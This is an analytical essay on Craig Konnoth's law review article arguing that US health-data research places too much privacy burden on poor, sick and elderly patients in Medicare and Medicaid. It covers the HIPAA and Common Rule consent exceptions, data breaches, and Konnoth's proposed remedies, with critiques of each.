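# Craig Konnoth's "Health Information Equity" and the Fair Sharing of Burdens in Health Data Research

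## How patients' records become research data in the United States

Hospitals, insurers and government agencies in the United States routinely share patients' records with medical researchers. If this sharing is going to continue, which patients should bear the risk?

In *Health Information Equity*, a 2017 article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, Craig Konnoth, then a fellow at the university's law school, argues that research relies too heavily on the records of people who are poor, sick or old. Most writing on medical privacy is about whether researchers should have the data at all. Konnoth thought that debate was more or less settled, because the benefits of the research are so large, and asked how the risk should be shared.

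The article, which starts at page 1317 of volume 165, has two titles. It is called *Governing Health Information* in the May 2017 print issue and *Health Information Equity* on the journal's website. An earlier draft, also called *Governing Health Information*, makes a different argument. In the draft, Konnoth models the collection of health data on the income tax, while the abstract of the published article appeals to reciprocity, fair play and political equity and does not mention tax. The draft addresses only how to spread the risk if collection continues, and Konnoth takes no view there on whether anyone should collect the data.

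### From one clinic visit to another doctor's screen

Suppose a 70-year-old woman sees her doctor about an irregular heartbeat. The doctor types her symptoms, blood pressure and test results into her electronic health record, the digital file a provider keeps on a patient, and prescribes a blood thinner. To get paid, the clinic sends her insurer a claim with codes for the diagnosis and procedures, and the pharmacy sends another for the drug. These records, called claims data, contain little detail. They show that she had an irregular heartbeat and picked up a prescription, but not how high her blood pressure was or why the doctor chose that drug. But because every provider she visits bills the same insurer in much the same format, they bring a large part of her medical history together in one place.

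Later the insurer strips her name from a copy of her records and adds it to a research database with millions of others. A research team selects everyone with an irregular heartbeat, sorts them by which blood thinner they took, and counts the serious bleeds. The team might find that patients with weak kidneys bleed more on her drug than on a rival. This is secondary research, which reuses information first collected for another purpose, such as treatment or billing. In a clinical trial, by contrast, researchers recruit volunteers, assign the treatments and gather data to answer a question they fixed in advance. Secondary research can start without a question because, as Konnoth notes in the draft, software can search the records for correlations that nobody had thought to look for.

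The finding then goes into clinical decision support, software that advises doctors as they work. Some of this advice now comes from clinical algorithms trained on past records. When a doctor in another state starts to prescribe the same drug to a man with kidney disease, the software displays a warning. The doctor switches drugs, and the man's record, including how he fared, goes into the database. Policymakers use the term "learning health system" for this arrangement, in which data from each treatment feed research that guides later treatment.

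The heart patient is invented, but the draft cites similar real findings, such as harms from older antidepressants and sedatives, and genetic mutations that make the blood thinner warfarin a bad choice. It also cites a goal from a forum at the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, that up-to-date evidence should support 90 percent of clinical decisions by 2020.

The woman in the clinic may never hear about any of this. She bears an information burden, meaning the security risk and loss of control that come with the collection and reuse of her data.

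### Medicare, Medicaid and the federal networks

At 70, she very likely has Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs it. Medicaid covers people with low incomes. The states run it under federal rules and share the cost with the federal government. More than 130 million people depend on the two programs, according to *The Problem of Health Information Inequity*, The Regulatory Review's 2019 summary of Konnoth's article.

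These data appeal to researchers because all Medicare claims end up with one agency, whereas private insurance is split among many companies and employers, each with its own database. Konnoth's draft cites an estimate that the federal government holds one billion Medicare claims, and says that data collection tends toward large centralized systems like this one because they are the easiest to draw on. Policy has reinforced this tendency. According to the draft, the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, requires CMS to make its data available for research, and CMS has paid doctors and hospitals to put Medicare and Medicaid patients' records into electronic form.

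According to The Regulatory Review, CMS had by then opened more than 2,100 datasets on publicly insured patients to researchers, over a hundred times as many as in 2009. The count is a crude measure because it omits how many people each dataset covers and in how much detail, but growth on that scale is hard to dismiss. Konnoth's case centers on a separate question, whether this growth is unfair to the patients whose records are used.

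The draft also discusses three federal research networks:

- Sentinel, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to watch for harms from drugs already on sale, could by mid-2014 reach the prescription records of nearly 180 million Americans, though that total counts people twice if they changed insurance plans, and only about 48 million of the records were active.
- PCORnet, which grew out of the Affordable Care Act, joined 29 networks of health systems and patient groups, and Konnoth expected it to reach detailed data on 25 million patients.
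- The Precision Medicine Initiative's cohort is now the All of Us research program, which has enrolled hundreds of thousands of people toward a target of at least one million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

All of Us differs from the other two in that its participants sign up and provide blood or other samples along with their records. A patient can be in Sentinel without knowing that it exists.

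### Getting the data without asking the patient

Two sets of federal rules determine when patients' records may lawfully be used for research. The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, limits what providers and insurers may do with information that identifies a patient. The Common Rule covers research on human subjects that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. HHS and 15 other departments and agencies revised the Common Rule in January 2017, and researchers have had to comply with the new version since January 2019. Konnoth's draft discusses an earlier version. Both sets of rules require the patient's permission but list exceptions. The details below are from the regulations as of summer 2026.

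De-identification is the simplest way. HIPAA protects only information that could identify someone, so a hospital may share records once it removes the identifying details. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives two methods under *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. Under one, a statistical expert determines and documents that the risk of anyone identifying the patient is "very small". Under the other, the hospital deletes eighteen kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and full-face photographs, and must not actually know that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

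The eighteen identifiers include any date more exact than a year and any place smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a zip code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Removing these details hurts the research. Without exact dates, researchers in the blood-thinner study could not tell whether a bleed came a week or eight months after the prescription. The draft cites an estimate that removing identifiers shrank the usable data by 31 percent.

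De-identification also does not make a record permanently anonymous. A "very small" risk of re-identification can remain, and the hospital may keep a code that links each record back to its patient. Konnoth confines the draft to data that stay identifiable in some way, because researchers need to match a patient's records to follow that patient across several providers and years.

The Common Rule has a similar and arguably wider gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*, it does not apply at all to research on information from which the investigator cannot "readily" identify a living person.

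Researchers who need dates can use a limited data set. The eCFR lists sixteen direct identifiers that the hospital must remove, but exact dates, towns and full zip codes can stay, so a study team can see that a patient got a prescription on March 3 and had a bleed on March 10. Patients are protected mostly by contract. The recipient must sign a data use agreement that, among other things, forbids identifying or contacting them. HIPAA allows such sharing only for research, public health or the holder's own health care operations, and it does not require an ethics board's approval. A hospital that learns of a pattern of violations must try to stop it and, if that fails, cut off the data and report the problem to HHS.

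Some researchers need patients' names, for instance to match hospital records against another registry. Under the HIPAA provision on research in the eCFR, either an institutional review board (the ethics committee that vets research at a university or hospital) or a separate privacy board can waive the requirement for patients' permission, regardless of who funds the study. The board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal, that the researchers have plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as they can, and that the study would be impracticable without both the waiver and the identifiable data.

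The Common Rule, set out in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, has its own waiver with similar conditions. If a patient has been asked for broad consent to future research and has refused, no board may waive consent for that use of the patient's identifiable data. Oddly, this leaves a hospital that never asks with more freedom to use the data than one that asks and is refused.

A study of existing records may not need the Common Rule's waiver, because the rule exempts much secondary research. One exemption covers research on identifiable health information when HIPAA already regulates the investigator's use of it, which leaves HIPAA as the main check. Another covers federal agencies that study information the government collected for non-research purposes, as long as they comply with certain privacy statutes. Medicare claims seem to be a clear example of such information.

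The Common Rule also exempts federal studies of public benefit programs, with no equivalent exemption for private insurance. The exemption cites the sections of the Social Security Act that allow experiments in Medicaid and Medicare. For studies of benefit programs under state or local officials, consent can be waived even if the risk is more than minimal. These provisions lift only the Common Rule's requirements, and HIPAA still applies to the insurers and providers who hold the records. But they allow some kinds of research to be done without consent on people in public programs and not on people with private insurance.

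Before approving a study, a review board must find that "selection of subjects is equitable", but exempt studies do not need this finding. The requirement is about the only part of the Common Rule that addresses who bears the burdens of research, which is Konnoth's question.

Critics fault the HIPAA Privacy Rule both for allowing too much disclosure of patient information and for allowing too little (Evans 2023). Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, a law firm summary, lists amendments to the Privacy Rule among the final rules planned for 2026. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill 2026), a newsletter piece hostile to the administration, reports that HHS is also preparing to loosen the Common Rule.

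### Who is outside the rules

Whether HIPAA protects health data depends on who holds it. The law binds "covered entities," which The Century Foundation lists as providers such as doctors, clinics and pharmacies, and payers such as insurance companies, Medicare and Medicaid. No single law governs health data in the United States, as the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Placing Equity at the Center of Health Care Technology* (2022) points out, so the same blood pressure reading can be protected in one place and not in another. If the heart patient downloads her record to a phone app she chose, HIPAA generally does not cover the copy in the app.

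Insurers, sellers of record software and medical data firms also aggregate, analyze and sell the contents of electronic health records, according to *Data-Rich and Knowledge-Poor* (Enriquez-Sarano, 2021). Its abstract claims that private-sector studies of these records face no ethical review at all. That seems right for de-identified records, since neither HIPAA nor the Common Rule covers them. But it is too strong for identifiable records. Before a hospital or insurer can release those for research, HIPAA requires the patient's permission, a board's waiver or a data use agreement, even when a private company is paying.

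Enriquez-Sarano adds that academic scientists have mostly been unable to get enough electronic health records for large-scale analysis. This probably makes the government's files, which mainly cover people who are old or poor, more attractive to them.

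## Konnoth's case that the worse-off carry too much of the burden

Konnoth thinks this reliance on government files is unfair to the people in them. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reusing people's health data for research burdens those people.
2. Public programs concentrate the burden on people with low welfare, meaning how well off someone is overall, counting income, health, age and family circumstances.
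3. Better-off people can keep their data out of the shared pool and still benefit from the research.
4. So the distribution of the burden is unfair.

In the published article's abstract, Konnoth calls the problem overinclusion, meaning that a group supplies more than its fair share of the data. He complains that when research ethicists consider equity at all, they worry about having too little data on a group. The weakest part of his case is the claim that better-off people can keep their data out.

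### What reuse costs patients

Every time someone stores, transfers or searches a record, an unauthorized person might obtain it. Citing Konnoth's article, The Regulatory Review lists harms that include identity theft, medical and financial fraud, and insurance discrimination. A victim can lose a lifetime's savings or wait longer for treatment. Konnoth's draft also lists discrimination by employers and damage to a patient's reputation.

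Some of the burdens arise even without a breach, because people who fear for their privacy may stay away from doctors. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, privacy concerns kept more than half a million Americans from seeking early cancer treatment and millions more from mental health treatment. These figures appear to come from an estimate that HHS published in 2000, before the Privacy Rule took effect, and they concern privacy fears in general, so they are weak evidence about research today.

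In a summary of the published article, Konnoth notes that patients may also object to the research itself because they find it repugnant to their moral or religious beliefs. For example, a woman who opposes contraception might not want her records used to help test a new pill. Better security or removing her name would not address her objection.

The Regulatory Review cites a Government Accountability Office figure of 113 million breached health records in 2015, and adds that almost 90 percent of health care organizations admitted to a breach between 2014 and 2016. The 2015 total supports Konnoth's case much less than it appears to, because breaches at three private insurers make up more than 85 percent of it. Anthem lost data on nearly 79 million people, and Premera and Excellus lost data on roughly 10 million each. Some of these people were in Medicare or Medicaid plans that the companies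 ran, but most probably had private coverage.

The hackers also broke into the insurers' own business systems, which would have existed without any research. So the number shows that health data are insecure, but not that research makes them so or that publicly insured patients fare worse. The same is true of the 2024 attack that exposed data on about 190 million people at Change Healthcare, which processes claims for public and private insurers. The Maryland Health Care Commission notes that health care has more breaches through outside vendors than other industries do.

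Breaches can hurt people. Carroll (2019) reports in *Healthcare Data Hacking May Lead to Identity Thefts* that more than 70 percent of them have exposed demographic or financial details that could be used for identity theft. Breaches also remain common. AJMC (2026) reports an average of 47 a month from September 2025 through January 2026, although the total fell from 2024 to 2025.

Konnoth's draft has some more relevant evidence. Konnoth argues that opening CMS data to researchers makes the data more vulnerable to breaches than if a private company kept them to itself. The draft also cites a 2012 report by the HHS inspector general, which is old but concerns the patients at issue. The report found that CMS was not fully following the rules on notifying patients of breaches and offered Medicare patients no remedy afterward.

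### Who is in the public files

The second premise fits Medicaid well but Medicare less so, because Medicare's files include both retired executives and widows living on Social Security. Konnoth can reply that age is part of welfare, as it is in the tax code, but many people in their seventies are better off than many people in their twenties.

Sick people are more exposed to data collection, whoever insures them. Konnoth's draft cites a finding that sicker patients have more complete records. Healthy people see doctors less and may get their health information from fitness devices or checkups at work, sources that are not always subject to the same collection requirements.

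The premise also depends on a comparison with privately insured patients, whose data researchers use too. Konnoth concedes in the draft that most people outside Medicare and Medicaid still face some privacy risk. Two of the federal networks, PCORnet and Sentinel, draw largely on private health systems and insurers. The growth in CMS datasets does not show that publicly insured patients carry more than their share. For that, one would want to know how often researchers use the average Medicaid record and the average private one, and how easily someone could trace each to a patient.

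A federal project announced in May 2025 is better evidence. HHS's *NIH, CMS Partner to Advance Understanding of Autism Through Secure Access* (2025) says that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and CMS will build a platform for research using claims, electronic medical records and data from wearable devices. The first subject is autism, and according to Bloomberg Law, the platform starts with an agreement covering Medicare and Medicaid enrollees diagnosed with it. Disability Scoop's *HHS To Scrutinize Medicare, Medicaid Data On Enrollees With Autism* (2025) reports that NIH plans to extend the platform to chronic diseases more generally.

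The HHS autism project is very close to what Konnoth described. The causes of autism presumably do not depend on who pays the medical bills, but the project began with publicly insured people because the government already had their claims. Linking those claims to medical records and smartwatch data also reveals more about each person. HHS says the platform will comply fully with privacy and security laws. Compliance would not settle Konnoth's complaint, which is about whose data the government uses first.

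The benefit from this burden is also uncertain. Experts who spoke to Disability Scoop doubted that the project would find what causes autism. In a September 2025 letter, Senator Lujan supported more autism research but raised serious concerns about privacy and oversight (*Letter to HHS on Autism Data Science Initiative from Senator Lujan*, 2025).

The other recent case concerns immigration enforcement, not research. According to court filings in a lawsuit by Democratic-led states, Medicaid officials improperly shared data on millions of people with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which passed the data to the analytics company Palantir. Joffe-Block (2026) describes the filings in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*.

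The courts have given patients only partial protection. A federal judge in California issued an injunction limiting the use of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*, the judge has since ordered 22 states and the administration to agree on the injunction's scope. The judge was unsure how it should apply to people in Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a program that shields from deportation some immigrants who came to the country as children. In New York, another federal judge refused to block an HHS plan to share aid recipients' information with other agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

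The government that insures people on Medicaid may therefore use their records against them, a risk that most privately insured people do not face. But ICE got the data from the officials who run the program, and could have done so even if medical research had stopped years ago. The episode supports a broader worry about depending on public programs. It does not show that researchers place too much of the burden on poor patients, though it may well make some patients more afraid of any reuse of their records.

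### Can better-off patients keep their data out?

Konnoth identifies two ways patients can keep their data out of the shared pool, one of which is to pay for care out of pocket. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, federal regulation then requires providers to respect a patient's decision not to have health data collected.

The actual right under HIPAA is much narrower. If a patient pays in full for a service and asks the provider not to tell the health plan about it, the provider must agree, unless another law requires the disclosure. The right covers only disclosures to a health plan for payment or for the plan's or provider's business operations. The provider still records the visit, and researchers can still use the existing routes to get records without the patient's permission.

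Suppose a man pays cash to see a psychiatrist at a large hospital and asks the hospital not to tell his insurer. The visit stays out of his claims data. If the psychiatrist prescribes a drug, the man has to pay cash and make the same request at the pharmacy to keep the prescription out too. But the hospital can still share the record of the visit with researchers after removing his name.

A patient who wants to avoid data sharing would do better to choose a small practice that takes no insurance and shares no records with a research network. This is a real advantage for people who can afford it, and Konnoth mentions the freedom to pick any doctor. But few people can pay for heart surgery or years of cancer treatment out of pocket, and many who do pay cash are uninsured and poor. Konnoth acknowledges in a footnote to the draft that the choice to avoid data sharing is not necessarily tied to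 wealth and can depend on things like what an employer offers.

The other way out comes from *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Co.*, a 2016 Supreme Court case. Vermont required insurers to report claims to a state database covering all public and private payers. Liberty Mutual, which paid its workers' medical claims with its own money and hired an insurer to handle the paperwork, objected to handing over the data. The Court sided with the company, holding that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides state reporting requirements for such self-funded plans.

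The decision left a big gap in state databases, since most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans. The federal government could fill the gap because the Department of Labor has the authority to require reporting, but Konnoth says the department has "primarily sought information about plan financing" rather than data on patients' health.

Still, *Gobeille* is an odd way for the better-off to escape the burden, because workers do not choose how their employer funds its health plan, and a company's warehouse staff and chief executive may well be in the same plan. More importantly, the decision stops states from forcing a plan to report its data but does not prevent anyone from selling that data.

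Companies also sell a great deal of this data. MarketScan, a commercial database that researchers have used for decades, gets much of its data from large employers, including self-funded ones, and has covered well over 100 million people over the years. Optum, part of the same group as the insurer UnitedHealthcare, licenses another large claims database. Konnoth acknowledges this market in the draft, noting that private entities share de-identified data without their clients' consent.

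So the third premise is false as a general claim about privately insured people. Most of them cannot keep their data out of research, and many probably do not know that it is used. Konnoth could still make a narrower claim about publicly available data, since the published abstract refers to the "publicly available information pot." Commercial databases cost money, and their owners can refuse researchers access. Their records are also usually de-identified, but CMS also gives approved researchers files that can identify patients.

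That difference matters, but it does not clearly make the burden on privately insured patients lighter. Private studies of de-identified records need no ethical review, a gap that Enriquez-Sarano criticizes. If a company sells a patient's claims to dozens of buyers, that patient could easily lose more control than a Medicare patient whose claims go to a single university under a strict agreement. The premise holds only in a weaker form: a small group of people with enough money can avoid much of the data collection, and publicly and privately insured patients face somewhat different risks.

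### From unequal burdens to unfair ones

The claim that unequal burdens are wrong needs its own justification. In the published abstract, Konnoth appeals to "basic intuitions of reciprocity and fair play" and to broader accounts of social and political equity.

Reciprocity is the idea that people who receive a benefit owe something in return, and fair play applies this idea to joint projects. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people limit their own freedom for the sake of a joint project, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. Medical research based on patients' records looks like such a project. If a wealthy man keeps his own records out of research but gets a safer blood thinner because researchers studied bleeds in Medicaid patients, he is free-riding on those patients.

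Social equity also requires that society not place further burdens on people who already have less. Political equity concerns their standing as citizens. A government that takes data mainly from people who depend on it for health care seems to ask something of them that it does not ask of others.

There are two problems with objecting to Konnoth that Medicaid patients' data are a fair return for care funded mostly by taxpayers. Privately insured workers also get public help, because the value of their employer's coverage is exempt from income tax, but nobody asks them for their records in exchange. And most people on Medicaid have no realistic alternative, which makes it hard to treat enrollment as a fair trade.

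### The comparison with income tax

The earlier draft reaches a similar conclusion by comparing data collection to the income tax. Konnoth argues that both routinely take something from nearly everyone for the public good, and that both rely on things people would do anyway, like earning a living or seeing a doctor. He contrasts them with military conscription and clinical trials, which demand much more of a person and involve the body.

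Konnoth likes the comparison to taxation because people with very different views of justice accept the basic principles of taxation, if grudgingly, so he doesn't have to defend a full theory of justice. But he acknowledges that a reader who sees no duty to pay taxes will probably see no duty to provide data.

The draft takes three justifications for taxation and finds each of them in writing on medical research:

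- Under the benefit principle, people should pay society back for what they get from it. A narrow version counts only direct benefits, such as a pension. The broad version also counts the advantages of living in a society with laws, schools and healthy coworkers, and the rich get more of these.
- Under the redistribution principle, people who are better off should help those who are worse off. One reason is that a small gain means more to a poor person than a small loss means to a rich one.
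- Under the solidarity principle, contributing is a way to belong to a community and share in its work, as when governments raised taxes in wartime.

Konnoth then borrows two standards of tax fairness. Horizontal equity requires similar treatment for people who are similarly well off. Vertical equity requires better-off people to carry larger burdens. For health data, he says, this means sparing worse-off people from privacy risk where possible and shifting the risk to others.

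The three justifications do not support vertical equity equally well. Solidarity means that everyone should take part, so it is a good reason to end exemptions for the rich but a weak one for excusing the poor. Konnoth notes in the draft that the United States used the language of joint effort when it extended the income tax to less well-off people during World War II. Vertical equity has to rest on redistribution and the broad benefit principle, and Konnoth bases it on those two.

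The draft mentions a bigger problem with the tax comparison but does not follow it very far. Data, unlike tax money, is not used up. If a government needs $100 and starts collecting $40 of it from the rich, it can take $40 less from the poor. But if a database holds a million Medicaid records and someone adds a million records from privately insured patients, every Medicaid record is still there and roughly as exposed as before. The burden is more equal only because more people carry it. To help the Medicaid patients, researchers would also have to use Medicaid records less.

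The draft anticipates a different objection, that people owe only in proportion to what they receive, as the narrow benefit principle implies. On this view, it is unfair to take data from healthy people just to compare sick people with them, because the healthy get little out of it.

Konnoth replies that the present system fails even by this standard. A rich person will probably benefit directly from research on poorer people's data, so anyone who believes that people should give something in return for what they receive should want at least some of the risk to shift to the rich. He concedes that the objection will limit how much of it shifts.

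The reply works against a rich patient who takes the benefits and gives nothing, but it is not enough to establish vertical equity. If people owe in proportion to what they receive, sick people, who stand to gain the most from medical research, may owe the most data, whatever their income. To show that better-off people should carry more than an equal share, Konnoth still needs the broad benefit principle or a duty to help the worse-off, and the objector has accepted neither.

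## Konnoth's remedies and the objections from consent and research benefit

In the published abstract, Konnoth proposes collecting data from people beyond the worst-off groups, using the data more fairly, and creating a body to coordinate the work. Defenders of patient consent can object that these changes would expose more people without asking them. The changes could also be opposed by defenders of medical research, on the grounds that they would make good studies slower and more expensive.

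### Collecting from better-off patients

Konnoth would reach privately insured patients through the government's leverage over doctors who also treat publicly insured ones. According to The Regulatory Review, the published article proposes that CMS collect data from doctors who take both kinds of insurance and penalize those who do not comply. Since 90 percent of primary care providers accept Medicare or Medicaid, this would cover most people with private insurance. It would also get around *Gobeille*, because the data would come from doctors rather than employers' health plans.

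The rule would miss cash-only practices, where rich patients could most easily avoid having their data collected. Konnoth's draft goes further and proposes that every provider report on every patient, including those who pay out of pocket. One suggestion is that the federal government require states to make reporting a condition of a provider's license. That would probably fail in court, since Congress cannot order states to regulate on its behalf, though it could offer them money to do so.

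American data pools still depend on voluntary compliance, according to the Regenstrief Institute's *Reimagining real-world health data as essential public infrastructure* (2026). Federal agencies have mostly tried to make records easier to move. King's *Easier Access to Health Data Is a Good Thing, Right?* (2020) describes federal rules that changed how insurers, providers and patients share data. A 2024 rule lets CMS cut Medicare payments to hospitals and doctors who improperly block sharing. Konnoth had this kind of penalty in mind, but the rule does not require doctors to send all their patients' records to a research pool.

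States have tried to compel reporting and have often lost in court. Konnoth reviews the cases in a chapter of *Tools of Private Law* (Cohen, Baruch and colleagues, 2025). He writes that after *Gobeille*, 60 percent of employers can ignore their states' data mandates. A year later, a federal appeals court struck down a law requiring pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that run drug coverage for health plans, to disclose how they set prices. The Department of Labor has drafted a policy for self-funded plans to report claims voluntarily. Konnoth suspects the department didn't make reporting mandatory because it feared opposition.

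Konnoth advises states to defend these laws in terms that appeal to market-minded judges. Courts have upheld laws that force insurers to accept any willing doctor, citing patients' freedom of choice. A state could likewise argue that its claims database helps people compare prices for a hip replacement, as websites in Colorado, New Hampshire and Maine let them do. This argument might save some databases, but it supports publishing prices better than it supports letting researchers study everyone's diagnoses.

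In the draft, Konnoth also anticipated challenges based on free speech and on the constitutional limits on taking property. Drug companies challenged an Oregon law on reporting drug prices on those grounds. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, a federal appeals court reversed a ruling that had favored the industry. The reversal is encouraging for reporting mandates in general, although drug prices are much less sensitive than patients' records.

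Konnoth wants data from healthy people too, and the draft would extend mandates to fitness devices and workplace wellness programs. Researchers need healthy people for comparison and to learn how much normal bodies vary. But state law has moved the other way, with Washington and Nevada passing consumer health data laws in 2023, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *How States Have Approached Consumer Health Information After Dobbs*. Schmit (2024) notes that new state privacy laws require stricter consent for sensitive health data but generally exempt governments and organizations that HIPAA already regulates. These laws can therefore give a runner's heart rate data protection that a Medicaid claim does not get.

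CMS has introduced a payment model called ACCESS that pays providers for using wearables and other digital tools, according to the Health Affairs newsletter *Join Us*. The payments are for care, not research, but the model covers Medicare patients, so it will produce more device data about a group whose burden Konnoth wanted to reduce.

### Who gives in to a gift card?

Konnoth would also pay people to get checkups that produce data. The Regulatory Review lists state tax deductions and insurance discounts or gift cards from employers, some of which depend on a person's cholesterol, blood pressure or body mass index.

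Discounts and gift cards put the most pressure on low-paid workers. Federal rules let employers offer incentives worth up to 30 percent of the cost of individual coverage for meeting health targets. On a $9,000 plan that is $2,700, which is 9 percent of pay for a worker who earns $30,000 and a little over 1 percent for a manager who earns $200,000. The manager can more easily afford to forgo the money and keep her health information private. In *AARP v. EEOC* (2017), a federal court found that the government had not justified treating disclosure as voluntary when incentives are this large.

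Rewards for good results are worse still, because poorer people are in worse health on average. A cleaner with high blood pressure could hand over his data and still miss the discount. A tax deduction, by contrast, is worth most to people in high tax brackets and nothing to someone who owes no income tax. It would bring in the people Konnoth wants, but it would pay the rich to contribute data he thinks they already owe.

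### Drawing samples from better-off patients

The second remedy changes which of the records already collected researchers use. Konnoth points out that a study needs only enough patients for a statistically reliable answer, so researchers have some choice about whose records to expose. If they are reasonably sure that income does not affect the result, they should mainly use the records of people with higher incomes. Konnoth would also retire people's records at some point after researchers have used them in several studies.

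Suppose a database holds 70,000 low-income and 30,000 high-income patients, and a study of a drug's side effect needs 20,000 of them. The side effect affects 4 percent of the low-income patients and 2 percent of the high-income patients, so the true rate across the database is 3.4 percent.

| | Proportional sample | Shifted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income records used | 14,000 (20%) | 5,000 (about 7%) |
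| High-income records used | 6,000 (20%) | 15,000 (50%) |
| Expected rate before reweighting | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Expected rate after reweighting | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Standard error after reweighting | about 0.13 points | about 0.20 points |

The shifted sample spares 9,000 low-income patients, but its raw result makes the drug look safer than it is. Reweighting corrects this by counting each group according to its share of the database, which gives 3.4 (70 percent of 4 plus 30 percent of 2). The reweighted estimate is less precise, however. Its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to push the estimate from the truth, rises by about half because so much of the estimate depends on only 5,000 low-income patients.

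Researchers could restore the precision by adding records, but this would undo most of the benefit. Even with 15,000 high-income patients in the sample, they would need about 12,400 low-income patients to match the proportional sample's precision, and that sample used 14,000. The remedy sacrifices little precision only when the side effect is about equally common in both groups, the case Konnoth has in mind, and someone usually has to study low-income patients first to know whether it is.

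Researchers also need to know who is poor. Konnoth (2018), in *Data Collection, EHRs, and Poverty Determinations*, finds current data on poverty too imprecise for research and suggests checking them against information from employers and benefit programs. That would mean gathering more information about poor people to reduce their share of the research burden. Retiring overused records has a similar drawback, since someone must keep a list of which studies used which patients' records.

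The draft would give networks that shift risk fairly priority for research grants. This is practical because funders would need no new law to ask applicants to justify their choice of records, but there is little sign that funders have taken up the idea.

### One agency in charge

Konnoth's third remedy is a coordinating body, based on existing law if possible. In the draft, Konnoth would give the job to the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, an HHS office that had until then played a supporting role. The office would collect the data or control access to them, and other agencies would go through it. Konnoth also imagines an annual deadline, like the one for tax returns, by which people must check their health records for errors.

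One worry about a central office is that a single breach could expose everyone. Konnoth replies that the data can stay in many places, with researchers receiving only counts and results, and that one workforce is easier to train than hundreds. These are reasonable answers to the danger of hackers and careless staff, but they do not help much if the government misuses the data, as the transfer of Medicaid records to ICE shows. The office would also need a firm legal ban on sharing data with law enforcement.

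The European Union has come closer to Konnoth's plan than the United States. *The European Health Data Space* describes a regulation that obliges holders of health data to share them for research through official access bodies, inside secure computing environments. Most of its research provisions apply only from 2029, so nobody yet knows how well they work. The regulation also generally lets people opt out, whereas Konnoth's draft would not. In the United States, the Regenstrief Institute proposal would govern health data like a public utility, with required standards and oversight but no central government database.

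### The case for asking patients

Adding privately insured patients to the research files would leave Medicaid patients about as exposed as before and subject more people to a risk they never agreed to. If the unfairness is that rich people can say no and poor people cannot, letting poor people say no too could also address it.

Technology has strengthened this already strong objection. *From Pandemic Response to Kill the Clipboard* describes a free app, CommonHealth, that lets Americans gather their own records from more than 12,000 sources and share them. Asking patients for permission is therefore more practical than it was when Konnoth wrote. According to *New Horizons for Consumer-Mediated Health Information Exchange*, studies of patients' attitudes show that giving them more control over who sees their data can address their worries about confidentiality. Patients who object to the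 research itself, however, would still need a right to refuse.

The draft raises several objections to individual consent, in which each patient agrees to a particular project. A study may need permission from millions of people. Patients can veto the use of their own records but have no say in which projects go ahead, and each can refuse in the hope that others will agree. Giving patients control of their records can also backfire, because, as Pasquale (2017) warns in *Redescribing Health Privacy*, the easier it is for people to obtain their records, the harder it is to refuse anyone who asks for them. For example, a job applicant with her full medical history on her phone can no longer tell an employer that it would be a lot of work to collect.

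Under broad consent, a patient agrees once to all future research and leaves the choice of projects to whoever holds the data. This solves the paperwork problem but gives patients even less control. Some programs try to compensate by consulting the public, with mixed results. England's care.data project held "listening events" about its plan to share medical records, but *Citizen science or scientific citizenship?* finds it unclear whether they affected the project's design.

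Others would make patients the owners of their data. Contreras (2019), in *The False Promise of Health Data Ownership*, describes startups that offer to sell people's health information for them and keep a share. Contreras opposes ownership because health information is hard to define or possess exclusively, and because owners could make valuable research too expensive. Lawmakers would also struggle to correct mistakes in an ownership system, since the Constitution limits what the government can do to property. Contreras prefers to regulate research and compensate people whose privacy is violated. Ownership also might not fix the unequal burden that concerns Konnoth, because people who need money are the most likely to sell, and the poor could again end up supplying most of the data in return for a small fee.

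A data cooperative seems more promising, because its members decide together. In *SALUSCOOP*, Guanyabens (2020) describes a non-profit cooperative in Barcelona that helps people manage their data for the common good and make them available to researchers. *Sharing Patient-Controlled Real-World Data Through the Application of the Theory of Commons* (Hager, Lindblad and colleagues, 2021) proposes treating such data as a knowledge commons, a resource that a group shares. But only people who join a cooperative have a say in it, and Konnoth complains that private organizations often design such arrangements on their own and don't have to answer to participants.

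### Can a majority protect a poor minority?

In the draft, Konnoth proposes replacing individual consent with democratic consent. Elected representatives would decide what data to collect and why, as they do with taxes, and their decision would bind everyone. He draws on the bioethicist Lynn Jansen, who argues that consent prevents exploitation because a patient who agrees to a study comes to share its goals. Konnoth thinks citizens can share those goals indirectly, by taking part in the community's decision.

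This is hard to accept when applied to people who lose the vote. A woman who opposes contraception does not come to share the goals of contraceptive research just because her candidate lost. Konnoth could reply that the same is true of every tax and law. But he began with a complaint about burdens on people with little power, who have the most to fear from majority rule.

Konnoth argues that a majority would stop researchers from exploiting people who are too altruistic for their own good. It might, but it has less reason to stop a practice it benefits from. Privately insured people outnumber people on Medicaid, and they get better drugs from the research while others bear much of the risk. Older people on Medicare vote in large numbers and can probably protect their own interests, but many people on Medicaid are children, who cannot vote. An elected Congress also opened CMS data to researchers.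 Konnoth answers, correctly, that the public never properly debated the matter, but a debate would not change who benefits.

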